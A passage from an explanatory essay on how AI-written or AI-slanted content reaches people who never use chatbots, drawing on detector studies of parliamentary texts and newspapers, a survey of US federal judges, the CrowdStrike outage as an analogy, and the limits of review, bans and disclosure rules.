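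**Parliaments and ministries.** Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI-written versions of them, then applied it to newer texts. The British texts are written statements, which ministers normally make, so they also give limited evidence about AI use in ministries. The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals from members of parliament.

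| Share of texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Most recent period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The first column is the detector's false alarm rate. Subtracting it suggests that AI wrote or heavily edited at least one paragraph in about 13 percent of British statements in early 2026. The 2.1 percent figure for whole British texts is less reliable because it covers only four months and probably fewer than ten statements. The Swedish rise is steadier and is based on many more texts.

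In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of US federal judges below the Supreme Court (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who responded, just over 60 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose. Judges used tools built for lawyers more often than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

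Only 22.3 percent of the judges in the sample responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. If none of the non-respondents had ever used AI, the true share of users would be about 14 percent. Even 14 percent of the 1,738 judges in the survey's population would be about 240 people, whose rulings bind everyone who appears before them. All 1,738 are roughly one in 150,000 American adults, so their AI use would never show up in a national poll.

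These surveys establish that non-users live under decisions that AI may have influenced, and that counting non-users does not measure this exposure. None of the surveys shows that AI changed a ruling, a policy or an editorial line. The closest evidence of an actual effect is the Chinese hospital trial, in which doctors' judgement did not cancel the chatbot's slant.

### An outage on fewer than one computer in a hundred

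On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations and appointments. The damage was disproportionate to the number of machines because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations on which other people depend.

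More than 99 percent of Windows computers kept working, but that did not help passengers whose check-in desks had closed, some of whom might not even have owned a computer. A limit on the total number of users would not have guarded against this danger, but a limit for each industry, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed, might have.

The comparison with AI influence is limited in two ways. A crashed computer stops work whatever its operator thinks, but a slanted answer affects a ruling only if the judge accepts it, so AI influence has a weaker effect on each person's work. The crash was also obvious within minutes, whereas a slight slant in a legal research tool could go unnoticed for years. The weaker effect may therefore do more harm in the end, though nobody has measured how strong it is for AI or how long it goes unnoticed.

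### Review, rivals and rules

Defenders of institutions can reply that institutions have protections a lone chatbot user lacks. Editors check reporters' work, and rival newspapers have reasons to expose one another's errors. Opposing lawyers look for mistakes in each other's arguments, and higher courts can overturn a ruling. Organisations can also set rules for using AI.

Review works best against mistakes that someone can look up. If an AI tool invents a court case, the other side's lawyer can search for it and find nothing. But if the tool lists ten real cases that favour landlords and leaves out five that favour tenants, the lawyer will find every case it cites. Newspapers often miss even the mistakes that can be looked up. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41 percent of the published online articles that the detector labelled fully AI-generated.

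Reviewers may also use the same tools as the people they review, and so miss the same errors. Jaitley and colleagues found that judges who use AI tend to have staff who use it too.

Rivals are a better protection where they exist, because institutions differ a good deal in how much they use AI. Among newspaper owners, the detector flagged more than 15 percent of articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media but fewer than 1 percent at Hearst and Nash Holdings. Readers with access to both kinds of newspaper can compare them, but that doesn't help people in towns with only one small paper, and small papers use AI more. People have even less choice in court, since they rarely get to pick their judge.

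A single rule can limit AI's influence more than thousands of individual non-users can. When a judge bans AI in chambers, the ban covers everyone whose case comes before that judge, including people who use chatbots every day. This is like immunising a hub in the epidemic models. About a fifth of the judges in the survey formally prohibited AI use and another 17.6 percent discouraged it, while a third permitted or encouraged it and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had offered them no training.

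Disclosure rules are less burdensome than bans and leave people free to use AI where it helps, but so far few institutions have them, and fewer follow them. Of 200 American newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked, 186 had no public policy on AI, and only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, advises its members to label documents written with AI and to name the tool. Its advice is not binding, and Suvanto and colleagues found no British or Swedish text that disclosed AI use. Someone who avoids chatbots to avoid their influence therefore cannot reliably tell when a newspaper article or a minister's statement came partly from one.
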